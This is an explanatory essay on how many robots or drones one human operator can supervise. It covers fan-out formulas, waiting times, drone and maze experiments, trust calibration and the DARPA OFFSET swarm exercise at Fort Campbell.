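The share of time when two units need help is therefore 3/4 of the share with one. By the same reasoning, the share with one is 4/4 of the share with none, the share with three is 2/4 of the share with two, and the share with four is 1/4 of the share with three. If *p* is the share of time when no unit needs help, the five shares are *p*, *p*, 0.75*p*, 0.375*p* and 0.094*p*. They must add up to 1, so *p* is about 0.31, and the operator is busy for the other 69 per cent or so of the time.

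An operator who is busy 69 per cent of the time with 5-minute interactions finishes one every 5 ÷ 0.689, or 7.25, minutes on average. With four units, each gets a turn every 29.0 minutes. It works for 20 of those minutes and receives attention for 5, so its average wait is 4.0 minutes. The average number of units working at any moment is 4 × 20 ÷ 29.0, or about 2.8. The same calculation for three and five units gives the other rows of this table.

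| Units | Operator busy | Average wait for attention | Units working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 3.2 |

With five units, the operator is idle for a fifth of the time, but the average unit still waits longer for attention than the help itself takes, because requests come in bunches and the operator cannot handle them in advance. If four units never needed help at the same time, an average of 3.2 would be working, the same as with five units and random timing.

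Each new unit also adds less than the one before. The fourth adds 0.56 of a working unit, the fifth adds 0.45 and a sixth would add 0.33. The average number of working units cannot exceed four, however large the fleet, because the operator can restart only one unit every 5 minutes and each then runs for 20 minutes. The 2004 formula also gives four for units that stand still during an interaction.

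Under the 70 per cent rule, the limit would be four units, since a fifth would keep the operator busy 80 per cent of the time. But in the calculation, waits keep getting longer as units are added, without a sudden change at 70 per cent. Whether five is too many depends on whether a unit can wait safely. For a drone circling within range of enemy missiles, an average wait of six minutes is probably unacceptable, and some waits will be much longer.

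A person may do worse than this imaginary operator, who works as fast at 80 per cent utilisation as at 55. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* proposes one remedy, which is to make busy operators rest. In the system that *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes, the computer suggests a break whenever a task leaves the operator's utilisation above a threshold. The length of the break is

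τ × log(current utilisation ÷ best utilisation),

where τ reflects how quickly the measured utilisation falls during idle time. If τ is 10 minutes, an operator who is at 80 per cent and works best at 60 gets a break of just under 3 minutes. The catch is that every waiting unit then waits 3 minutes longer. The break helps only if the operator is enough faster or more accurate afterwards to make up for it.

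### Three ways for a drone to wait

The queue calculation also assumes that the operator notices every request immediately. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption in their 2008 study and divided a vehicle's waiting time into three parts:

- Interaction waiting: the vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong, decides what to do and gives the command.
- Queue waiting: the vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one.
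- Waiting from lost situation awareness: the vehicle needs help, but the operator has not realised it.

Suppose two rovers get stuck at the same moment. The operator turns to the first, which waits while the operator thinks. The second waits until the first interaction ends. A third rover, whose message the operator has not read, may wait several more minutes even after the operator is free.

Interaction time already includes the first kind of waiting, so Cummings and Mitchell add only the other two to the formula. With WT for their sum, it becomes

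fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

For the four units in the queue example, this gives 20 ÷ (5 + 4.0) + 1, or 3.2, instead of 5. If the operator also took an average of 3 minutes to notice each problem and the queue stayed the same, the result would drop to about 2.7.

Adding waiting time to the denominator treats waiting as if it took up the operator's time. This makes sense for unnoticed problems if the operator could have been dealing with them, but it makes less sense for queues. While one drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another, and the original formula already counts that work. The revised formula is easier to defend as a penalty for leaving vehicles unattended than as a measure of how much an operator can do.

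The calculated fan-out also depends on how many units the operator had when the waits were measured. In the queue example, with the same operator and the same kind of units, the waits give a fan-out of 3.7 with three units, 3.2 with four and 2.8 with five. A result above the number tested, as with three units, suggests that the operator could take on more, while a result below it, as with four or five, suggests that the operator already has too many.

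### Twelve people with four drones each

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Most were military officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then did two 30-minute sessions. Each session had 19 targets, and a drone had to arm and fire at each one within set time windows. The plan changed 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one, for example because a new threat appeared or a drone developed a fault. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike, which would take hours.

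Cummings and Mitchell compared four versions of the display that helped operators manage the schedule, with three people using each:

- manual: a text table of targets, deadlines and expected arrival times
- passive: the same information on a coloured timeline
- active: the timeline, with warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- superactive: the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

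Waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, an increase that was not statistically significant. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues. Mitchell and colleagues, who give a fuller account of the same experiment, report that queues made up a much smaller share of waiting time, although it rose from 5 to 11 per cent as the plan changed more often.

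Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or failed to turn one round before it flew into a dangerous area. Cummings and Mitchell describe the operator as inactive during these waits. If so, the waits count as idle time, and an operator could be well below 70 per cent utilisation while a drone circled unattended. Keeping operators below that threshold gives them time to check their drones, but does not guarantee that they will notice which one needs attention.

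It is harder to say how much of this was really lost awareness. Mitchell and colleagues sorted the waits afterwards using mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. They counted a wait as interaction if the operator had selected the waiting drone, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another drone and then moved promptly to the waiting one. They counted all other waits as lost awareness, which could include cases where the operator knew about the drone and had decided to leave it.

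One operator became confused about a drone's route, tried several wrong routes, and then gave up on its remaining targets. The drone circled for more than seven minutes while he guided two of the others almost exactly along their best routes. Another operator who fell behind tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them until he, too, gave up on one. Abandoning a drone can be a sensible response to overload, and it calls for a remedy other than a better alarm.

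Unnoticed waiting had a correlation of −0.89 with the mission score, compared with −0.59 for queues and −0.26 for interactions. The first figure overstates how much waiting alone explains, because the waiting time and the score partly reflected the same mistakes. A missed target both reduced the score and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting time, and a drone in a dangerous area could lose points for being hit while its waiting time accumulated.

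Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate the time an operator needs to reorient when turning from one drone to another, because their software recorded when the operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation. A later NASA experiment, in which pilots supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted them around temporary no-fly zones, offers indirect evidence that reorientation matters. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson found that the time until a pilot first sent a drone a new route helped to predict workload ratings. Using this time and other measures, they correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the time whether a pilot's rating for mental demand would be in the upper or lower half, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. But that time includes working out the new route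 as well as reorienting. The analysis also covered only ten pilots, who had to tell a researcher what to do because pandemic rules kept them away from the controls.

### Advice that made people worse

The active display highlighted periods on the timeline when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested moving a target's deadline to spread out the work. Under the heavier workload, however, the people who used it scored significantly lower than those with the superactive display and had the longest unnoticed waits.

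They had become absorbed in the schedule. To move a deadline, an operator had to send a request, which the simulation approved with probability

1 − e^(−t/450),

where *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request 15 minutes ahead succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and one made a minute ahead only 12 per cent. Each reply took five seconds, and the operator could keep asking. Participants did not know the formula, though they did know that it was better to ask early. Many kept trying until the last moment instead of giving up on a target.

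Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate small chances. But the persistence may have been more reasonable than it looks. If the simulation decided each request independently, someone who asked every five seconds through the final minute had a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. The main drawback was that this took a minute of attention, during which the other three drones might need help. An approval could also create another problem, because a new deadline for one target usually changed the arrival times at later ones.

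People with the active display, and to some extent those with the passive one, also stopped looking at the map. They sent drones straight through dangerous areas, or tried to fire when the timeline showed a target was due but the drone was circling somewhere else. Those with the plain text table had to keep comparing it with the clock on the other screen, so they regularly looked at both screens. They felt overworked even in the easier session, but did about as well as those with the passive timeline.

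The advice drew the operator's attention to a problem perhaps ten minutes away while a drone needed help immediately. It added another task that competed with the drones, as the chat window had in the missile experiment. An adviser that showed only the next few minutes, or showed nothing while a drone was in trouble, might have produced a different result.

### Letting the computer act unless someone objects

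The superactive display acts unless a person vetoes it, a method called *management by exception*. This keeps routine actions out of the operator's queue. Under *management by consent*, the computer waits for approval, so every action gives the operator a short task. With many vehicles, those approvals can add up to more than one person can handle.

The superactive group had the highest scores and the least waiting. Even so, when Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity for this group was 36 per cent lower than under the original formula. The reduction was larger for the other displays, up to 67 per cent. Automating the firing had cut the queue, but operators still had to notice when a drone needed a new route.

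Messages during the sessions told participants to spare certain targets in the original plan, so they also had to notice when the computer was about to fire at one. Drones destroyed such targets eight times, once in the easier sessions and seven times in the harder ones. These mistakes were more common with the manual and superactive displays, though eight cases are too few to establish a difference. Mitchell and colleagues suspect complacency in the superactive group, whose members were willing to change routes but seemed to regard firing as the computer's job.

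The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how serious such mistakes can be. In its automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire, which is of little use if they cannot tell in that time whether the computer is right. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues call the displays confusing and often incorrect, and say the operators lacked training on a very complex system.

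In another drone experiment, which Mitchell and colleagues review, Heath Ruff and colleagues found that consent gave better performance and awareness than exception when people supervised up to four drones. In a later study, Ruff's group initially found no difference, perhaps because participants tended to carry out the computer's recommendation by hand before the time for a veto ran out. But in an experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, operators working by consent got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and so approved more attacks on things that were not targets. Which method lets one person supervise more drones seems to depend on how often the computer is wrong, and on whether the operator has enough time and information to notice the errors.

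### An upper limit measured with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell say their formula is meant to set an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not to predict the exact number. They also caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalize. With three people per display, one unusually good or bad operator makes up a third of the group. The comparison between the easier and harder sessions is more reliable because all 12 people did both.

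Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones. The reductions of 36 to 67 per cent are therefore differences between the results of two formulas, and nobody tested whether people could handle the number of drones that either formula gave. As the queue example showed, we cannot directly infer what would happen with three or six drones from waits measured with four.

Even "upper limit" may be too strong. The participants were not experts, and Mitchell and colleagues expect more training and a better interface to reduce unnoticed waiting, so a well-trained operator might exceed a limit calculated from beginners. They think unnoticed problems would still be the largest source of delay, and would limit how many vehicles one person can supervise however autonomous the vehicles become. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes well beyond the data, because a drone that almost never needs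 help gives its operator very little to overlook.

For the air-defence mission, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put one person's capacity at about five drones, compared with up to 12 missiles. The missile operators only had to choose where the missiles went. The drone operators also had to change routes, manage deadlines and schedule damage checks, and most had to arm and fire the weapons.

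## Mixed teams and misjudged robots: later tests of the formula, 2005–2025

So far, each operator has supervised copies of a single machine. A real team might combine a robot that needs help every few seconds with one that works alone for minutes, so there is no single neglect time to put into the formula. In 2005, Crandall and colleagues proposed a test for whether one person can manage such a team. They also checked whether measurements of individual robots could predict how well a team would do. Later experiments raised the more basic problem that measured neglect time can depend on the operator's judgement as well as the robot's abilities.

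### Distracting the operator on purpose

To measure neglect time, the researchers had to stop operators from returning to a robot early. They used the method of Crandall and Goodrich's maze sessions, in which arithmetic or a second robot kept the operator away. The operator directed a robot for as long as he or she wanted and then clicked a button. The software blocked access to that robot for a random time, between 10 and 60 seconds for a robot that followed a series of markers.

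The researchers scored a robot's performance as the distance it gained towards its goal divided by the distance it could have covered at top speed. The simulated robots could travel 30 inches a second, so one that got 15 inches closer in a second scored 0.5. A robot moving away from its goal had a negative score.

Averaging the scores over many absences gives the neglect curve. A second curve shows performance after the operator returns, when it may keep falling until the operator has worked out what the robot is doing. The two curves and a chosen standard of performance together give the robot's neglect and interaction times.

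Crandall and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot in a condemned building, with boxes for obstacles. The operators were eight students who had driven the robot before, and the distraction was Tetris. In simulation, a robot that followed markers on a map still worked at about 40 per cent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while one that was told what to do at the next junction achieved almost nothing. The real marker-following robot also tolerated neglect better, but the junction method now reached a higher peak, mainly because the real robot did not know exactly where it was, so a marker on the map did not always match the right place in the building. Simulated robots never had this problem, so neglect times from a simulator may be too long.

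### Which robots can share an operator

The test for a mixed team is that each robot must be able to wait while the operator attends once to every other robot. In symbols, for every robot *i*,

NT of robot *i* ≥ sum of the IT of all the other robots.

If all *n* robots are identical, this becomes NT ≥ (*n* − 1) × IT, or *n* ≤ NT ÷ IT + 1, which is the 2003 formula.

Suppose one person has to direct a surveying robot, a carrier and a scout, with these times in seconds:

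| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time needed for the other two | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor | 60 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Carrier | 40 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Scout | 20 | 5 | 25 | No |

The team fails because of the scout, even though the three attention demands (10 ÷ 70, 15 ÷ 55 and 5 ÷ 25) add up to only 0.62. The operator would be free for more than a third of the time.

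The test is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the operator visits each robot once per round. If the operator goes from the surveyor to the scout, then the carrier, then back to the scout, a round takes 35 seconds. The scout is alone for 10 seconds and then for 15, the surveyor for 25, and the carrier for 20, all within their limits. If a team fails the test, a simple rotation will not work, but a different order might.

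Sometimes no order works. If the scout is paired with a robot that runs for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted help, the two take up only a quarter of the operator's time, but the scout cannot be left alone for 30 seconds. A single long interaction can therefore make a team unmanageable even when the operator has plenty of time overall.

The order of visits matters for identical robots too. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* compared taking requests in order of arrival with a rule that prioritizes tasks that let robots resume work sooner. The robots covered ground much faster under the second rule. The largest manageable team also depended on the rule, and was never smaller than the fan-out formula predicted. The simulated operator always followed the rule, but a real one has to notice which robot needs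 help and may choose badly.

Another way to make a team manageable is to expect less of it. If the scout's performance after 25 seconds alone is good enough, the simple rotation works. To compare such options, the 2005 method calculates each robot's average performance over a full cycle:

average performance = (IT × performance during interaction + NT × performance during neglect) ÷ (IT + NT).

A robot that averages 40 per cent of its capacity during 10 seconds of attention and 70 per cent during 30 seconds of neglect averages 62.5 per cent overall. The method adds these averages across the team, then searches for the control methods and performance standards that give the highest total while passing the test.

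### Predicting a team of three

To check the predictions, Crandall and colleagues first measured the curves with 13 people. Another 24 people then each directed three robots through the same mazes until they had collected nine goals. They told some robots what to do at the next junction and gave others a region to explore, where the robots planned their own route. The two types of robot allowed four kinds of three-robot team, and the mazes had three levels of complexity.

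Predicted and actual finishing times agreed closely in the simplest mazes. In more complex ones, people with two or three junction robots finished much sooner than predicted, as in the 2003 test. They parked robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot with no goal in its region. The researchers called this a "zone defense".

It worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the model treats each robot's job as separate. In exactly these cases, the model predicted that a third robot would add nothing. The model was probably right that one person could not keep three such robots moving. But a parked robot was still useful if the next goal appeared beside it, even though a measurement of fan-out would not count it as active.

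The model still ranked the teams in almost the right order, with 9 to 15 runs for each combination of team and maze. That makes it a reasonable tool for choosing between designs, but I would not use it to predict finishing times in tasks where robots can take over each other's work.

### Two, four, six and eight robots

Most of the experiments so far gave everyone the same number of units or tried only a few team sizes. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots fetched objects from an unmapped maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video image. The score was the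 number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

People with two robots collected just under eight objects on average. Those with six or eight robots collected about three more, with no real difference between six and eight. But teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The researchers therefore put fan-out at between four and six.

The first three columns of times below are their measurements, in seconds. The last two columns follow from those averages.

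| Robots | Interaction | Neglect | Waiting | Operator busy | Robots working or receiving help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 74% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 84% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 90% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 93% | 4.0 |

With eight robots, for example, a full cycle of interaction, neglect and waiting takes about 135.5 seconds. The operator spends 15.7 seconds of that on each robot, or about 126 seconds in all, and each robot spends half the cycle waiting.

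At the best team sizes, operators were busy for 84 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the 70 per cent limit from the missile experiments. This does not refute the limit, because the sessions were short, a waiting robot was safe until the final minute, and some of the interactions were probably unnecessary.

Neglect time more than doubled from the smallest teams to the largest, although the robots were the same. In a longer account of the experiment, Crandall and Cummings give two reasons. People with two robots had time to watch them and kept rerouting them when the robots seemed to behave oddly, which shortened the neglect periods. People with more robots tended to leave them alone until they arrived, and also sent them deeper into the maze, so the journeys took longer.

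This makes it hard to predict fan-out from a small trial. The 2003 formula gives a fan-out of 2.2 with the two-robot times and 4.3 with the eight-robot times. A company that tested its robots in pairs could conclude that one person can supervise only about two, when people had used their spare time giving those two more attention than they needed.

Adding waiting time, as Cummings and Mitchell proposed, removes most of the variation because longer neglect times and longer waits roughly cancel out. But the resulting estimate is between 1.6 and 1.8 for every team size, less than half the observed fan-out. A method based on the robots' performance predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from the six-robot sessions, so none of the methods consistently found the right range.

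### Why one number was not enough

Even a correct prediction of fan-out would leave out much of what a designer needs to know. Teams of six robots brought out more objects than teams of four, but also lost more robots. For an operator with the same capacity, a smaller team is better if losing a robot is as bad as leaving twenty objects behind, while a larger one may be better if the robots are cheap and the objects are people trapped in a building.

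Fan-out also doesn't show which part of the system to improve. Crandall and Cummings wanted separate measures of how well interactions work, how well a robot does alone, and how well the operator divides attention among the robots. In their data, people who took longer to find cities on the map had lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.72. A tool that helped operators identify objects might have raised scores without changing how the robots moved.

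Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped at each point. They found that operators with more robots chose the right one less often, even though the display marked robots that had reached their goals or found an object.

They then built a simulation that included how operators chose robots, how long they took to choose, and how the robots performed with and without attention. It predicted the general pattern of objects collected and robots lost, though its predictions were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes far from the one that supplied the data, especially when the data came from teams of two robots. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) continued this approach of modelling the whole team to predict the effects of changing its size or design. Such a model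 needs far more data than a formula that uses only two times.

### How long a robot can work, and how long its operator thinks it can

The change in neglect time between small and large teams shows that it combines how long a robot can operate on its own with how long the operator thinks it can. The operator's estimate affects when he or she returns to the robot. Perkins and colleagues separated the actual and estimated times in 2025.

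Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), uses this split to distinguish *potential fan-out* from *actual fan-out*. The robot's abilities set potential fan-out, the upper limit under ideal conditions. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the mismatch between the operator's attention and those abilities grows.

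A simple calculation, separate from Perkins's own model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator has seven robots. Each needs 10 seconds of attention, then works alone for exactly 60 seconds and stops safely. It also keeps working while it receives attention. Potential fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or 7. The operator returns to each robot when he thinks its time is up:

| Operator's estimate | Robots working, on average |
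|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.0 |
| 40 seconds | 5.0 |
| 60 seconds | 7.0 |
| 90 seconds | 4.9 |
| 120 seconds | 3.8 |

With an estimate of 20 seconds, the operator has time to help only two other robots before going back to the first, so he keeps circling among three robots that don't need him and the other four never get a job. With an estimate of 90 seconds, he gives all seven robots a job but returns to each one 30 seconds late. Each robot then works for 70 seconds of a 100-second cycle, so an average of 4.9 robots are working at a time.

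Extra robots would help only the operator who checks late, because the one who checks early has no attention left for them. With ten robots, the operator who checks late could use his 30 idle seconds to help the other three, and an average of seven would be working. This arrangement is reasonable if robots are cheap and stop safely, but not if a neglected robot could drive into a river.

The example also shows that the old formula can give too high an answer whether the operator returns late or early. If the operator comes back after 90 seconds and the time between visits is counted as neglect time, the formula gives a fan-out of 10, which is impossible with these robots. If the operator comes back after 20 seconds and the robot's true neglect time of 60 seconds is used, it gives 7, when only three robots are working. In their first study, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common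 fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved. Mancuso and Funke similarly treat fan-out as an upper bound, since it accounts for the task and its surroundings but not for workload or interruptions.

### Trust as a limit

Better robots may not raise fan-out if their operators don't believe in the improvement. Suppose an update lets the robots in the example work alone for 120 seconds instead of 60, raising potential fan-out from 7 to 13. An operator who still returns after 60 seconds can keep only seven working. Perkins concludes that how large a team can grow depends on the match between the robots' abilities and the operator's attention, not on autonomy alone.

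Operators who distrust a robot also spend more time checking it without giving a new command, which *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) counts as indirect interaction time. If the operator in the original example watches each robot for 10 seconds after giving a command, every interaction takes 20 seconds instead of 10. The robot still works for 70 seconds per cycle, so fan-out drops from 7 to 3.5. False alarms also waste attention. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) noted that the usual formula leaves them out and assumes that operators switch between robots under ideal conditions.

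Operators who trust their robots too much check on them too late. In the 2007 maze experiment, people lost robots partly because they misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city. Operators made needless corrections in small teams and late rescues in large ones. Telling them to trust their robots more would have helped with the needless corrections but might have made the late rescues worse.

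### Testing the split in an escape room

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games designed for research on the operator's estimates. In the first, a player sends robots to collect coloured letters, which serve as keys to a series of locks. The player has to open all the locks before time runs out, and one robot cannot do it alone.

Whenever players direct a robot, they also estimate how long it will work on its own. They then see its projected path and a countdown timer, both based on their estimate, instead of a continuous view of the robot. The researchers can calculate the robot's true working time from its distance and speed and compare it with the player's estimate. The software counts the active robots every second, which gives the measured fan-out.

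The second game has walls, traffic and more capable robots that can plan a path, search a room and carry out a queue of tasks. When a player interrupts a robot, the researchers have to estimate how long it could have worked without the interruption. They add the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its projected path. If a player steps in after 25 seconds and the remaining path would take 35, the robot's self-sufficient time is 60 seconds. The estimate may be wrong if traffic would have forced a detour, and the researchers acknowledge that it might need calibrating in heavy traffic.

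In three successive experiments, Perkins found that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly more accurately than the older models. The first experiment compared it with the two most common models. The second, reported in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new simulated task with uncertainty from the environment, the robots' behaviour and their interactions with people. It also showed that, after calibration for measurement error, the new model's predictions stay within a limit, while the older models' predictions do not. The dissertation extended the model to commands sent to a group of robots.

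It is harder to define a correct estimate when a robot's running time varies. Suppose a robot works for 60 seconds on average but is equally likely to stop at any moment. If an operator returns after 60 seconds, there is a 63 per cent chance that the robot has already stopped. After 30 seconds the chance is 39 per cent. Checking at 30 seconds looks premature compared with the average, but it may be sensible if a stopped robot causes trouble. Operators in the early maze trials also had good reason to step in before a robot stopped when they could see a dead end that it could not.

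The escape rooms leave several practical questions open. Their countdown timers reduce the need to remember when each robot will finish, but forgotten or unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment. The games also count any activity as acceptable performance, even fetching the wrong key. A player who checks late loses time but doesn't risk wrecking an expensive machine. Asking people for an estimate before every absence may also make them think harder about when to return.

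It is also unclear how well the model would predict fan-out for a system nobody has used yet. A robot's working time can be measured without an operator, but the operator's estimate has to be measured with people, and it will probably change as they gain experience. The maze results suggest that it may also change with team size. Measuring trust once, with a few robots and new operators, could therefore repeat the old mistake of measuring neglect time in a small team.

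## One commander and a hundred robots: the DARPA field exercise

The highest fan-out in the maze races was about nine. In November 2021, on a US Army training ground, one person sent out about a hundred real and simulated robots in a single shift. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns in this job and answered the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!" Unlike the maze operators, the commanders could start a whole group of robots with a single command and had a crew to look after the machines on the ground.

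### The exercise at Fort Campbell

The exercise was the sixth and last in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted infantry units to be able to use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). The defence companies Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system. Adams and her co-authors belonged to the Raytheon team.

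The site was a mock town with buildings, kerbs, trees and power lines. Raytheon's team used small commercial rovers and drones. The rovers cost about $3,600 each, and the four drone models cost between $750 and $3,900. A drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The team could also add simulated vehicles, which took commands in the same way as real ones.

A typical mission had three phases: survey the town for information, find an important target, and secure it. Printed codes on walls, roofs and boxes stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some also had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it. A printed code is much easier for a camera to recognise than an armed person. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, with false sightings to check, might have increased the commander's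 workload.

### What the commander saw and did

The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander could rotate, enlarge and move through. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, current task and planned route. Side panels listed the tasks in progress and the known hazards, and a synthetic voice announced failures.

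Before a mission, the team prepared a plan made up of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building or surrounding an area. The commander loaded the plan and started each stage with one action. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the plan contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles.

The commander then added tactics as information came in. To survey a building, the commander could point at it and choose the tactic. The software would then pick nearby robots with suitable cameras. The robots planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could automatically swap places with another. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

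### How effort grows with the number of robots

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) classifies control methods by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. If robots work independently and each needs its own commands, doubling their number doubles the effort, which is written O(*n*). The fan-out formula describes this case. If the operator sends one command to a group whose members coordinate among themselves, the effort is the same for ten robots as for a thousand, which is written O(1).

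An operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots if the operator has to coordinate them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and straighten it.

The commanders at Fort Campbell had to do all three kinds of work. Starting a prepared stage took one action, however many robots it involved. Choosing robots by hand took longer with each robot added. Some hazards required several robots to act at the same time, so one failure could spoil the attempt. In the last shift, a commander ordered five drones to one of these hazards, and only one took off.

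Group commands raise fan-out by spreading the interaction time over many robots. Suppose a commander takes 60 seconds to set up a tactic, and each robot then works for 15 minutes (900 seconds). If each tactic starts one robot, fan-out is 900 ÷ 60, or 15. If it starts ten, setup takes 6 seconds per robot and fan-out is 150.

But some robots will get stuck and need individual help. The operator's time per robot is then

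(setup time ÷ robots per command) + (share of robots needing help × time to help one).

If helping a robot also takes 60 seconds, and we ignore queues, fan-out comes out as follows:

| Robots per command | None need help | 1 in 10 needs help | 1 in 5 needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| 10 | 150 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 900 | 129 | 69 |

With large groups, the setup time per robot almost disappears, and fan-out is limited by problems with individual robots. If one robot in ten needs help, fan-out cannot exceed 150, however many robots each command starts. Improving the robots' ability to recover on their own then helps much more than making the menu faster.

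Kolling and colleagues point out that complex tasks will probably require the operator to divide a swarm into smaller groups. If the groups don't interfere with one another, the ordinary fan-out model applies again, with each group counted as one unit. Otherwise, the operator also has to manage the interference between them.

### Estimating the commander's workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. The researchers could not track the commander's eyes inside the headset, so they took the visual estimate from a model of a person supervising one aircraft.

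The 12 shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1 per cent) reached that threshold, equivalent to about half an hour out of nearly 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) Eight of the shifts included some overload, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

Some periods were much harder than the average. During the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The score peaked at 70 when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked above the launch area, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest overload that day came after the visitors left, when the commander was again trying to find out how many robots were still active and which drones needed new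 batteries.

The number of robots did not predict workload well. The 4-minute spell came the next day, during a communications failure, when the team was restarting the system with only 30 virtual vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

The software's workload estimates can register stress as physical work, because both raise heart rate and breathing. The commander on visitors' day gave the highest possible stress rating shortly before the start, and the software then reported heavy physical work, although the commander was not moving much. Some of the apparent overload may therefore have been stress. The commanders rated their own workload lower than the software did, at an average of 33 out of 100 compared with 47, but the experimenter asked for ratings only about every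 ten minutes. On the day of the communications failure, the one rating due during high workload was missed because of a distraction.

Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions, but give no mission scores and do not compare different team sizes under the same conditions. So we don't know whether 50 robots would have achieved as much as 91.

### Which hundred robots?

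On visitors' day, the team placed 91 real robots in the launch area, and 74 of them set out at least once in the first 35 minutes. So at most 74 were active at once, and the number fell steeply as hazards neutralised robots. The commander reached a total of 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 virtual ones.

The team's largest fleet had 140 real robots and about 50 virtual ones. Its two commanders sent out 110 different vehicles between them. Oregon State University's article says the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles at once, more than the paper reports for any shift in the final exercise.

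Taranta and colleagues report a higher figure for the Northrop Grumman team, with one person controlling 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts the two teams' combined total at more than 300. These are counts of robots under control, and the number doing useful work at a given moment may have been much lower.

The commander also had a lot of help. Safety spotters stood in the field, and other crew members changed drone batteries. Once enough neutralised drones had landed, someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. Another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use. The exercise therefore had far fewer than a hundred robots per person involved, and using the commander's ratio to estimate the staff that such an operation needs would be misleading.

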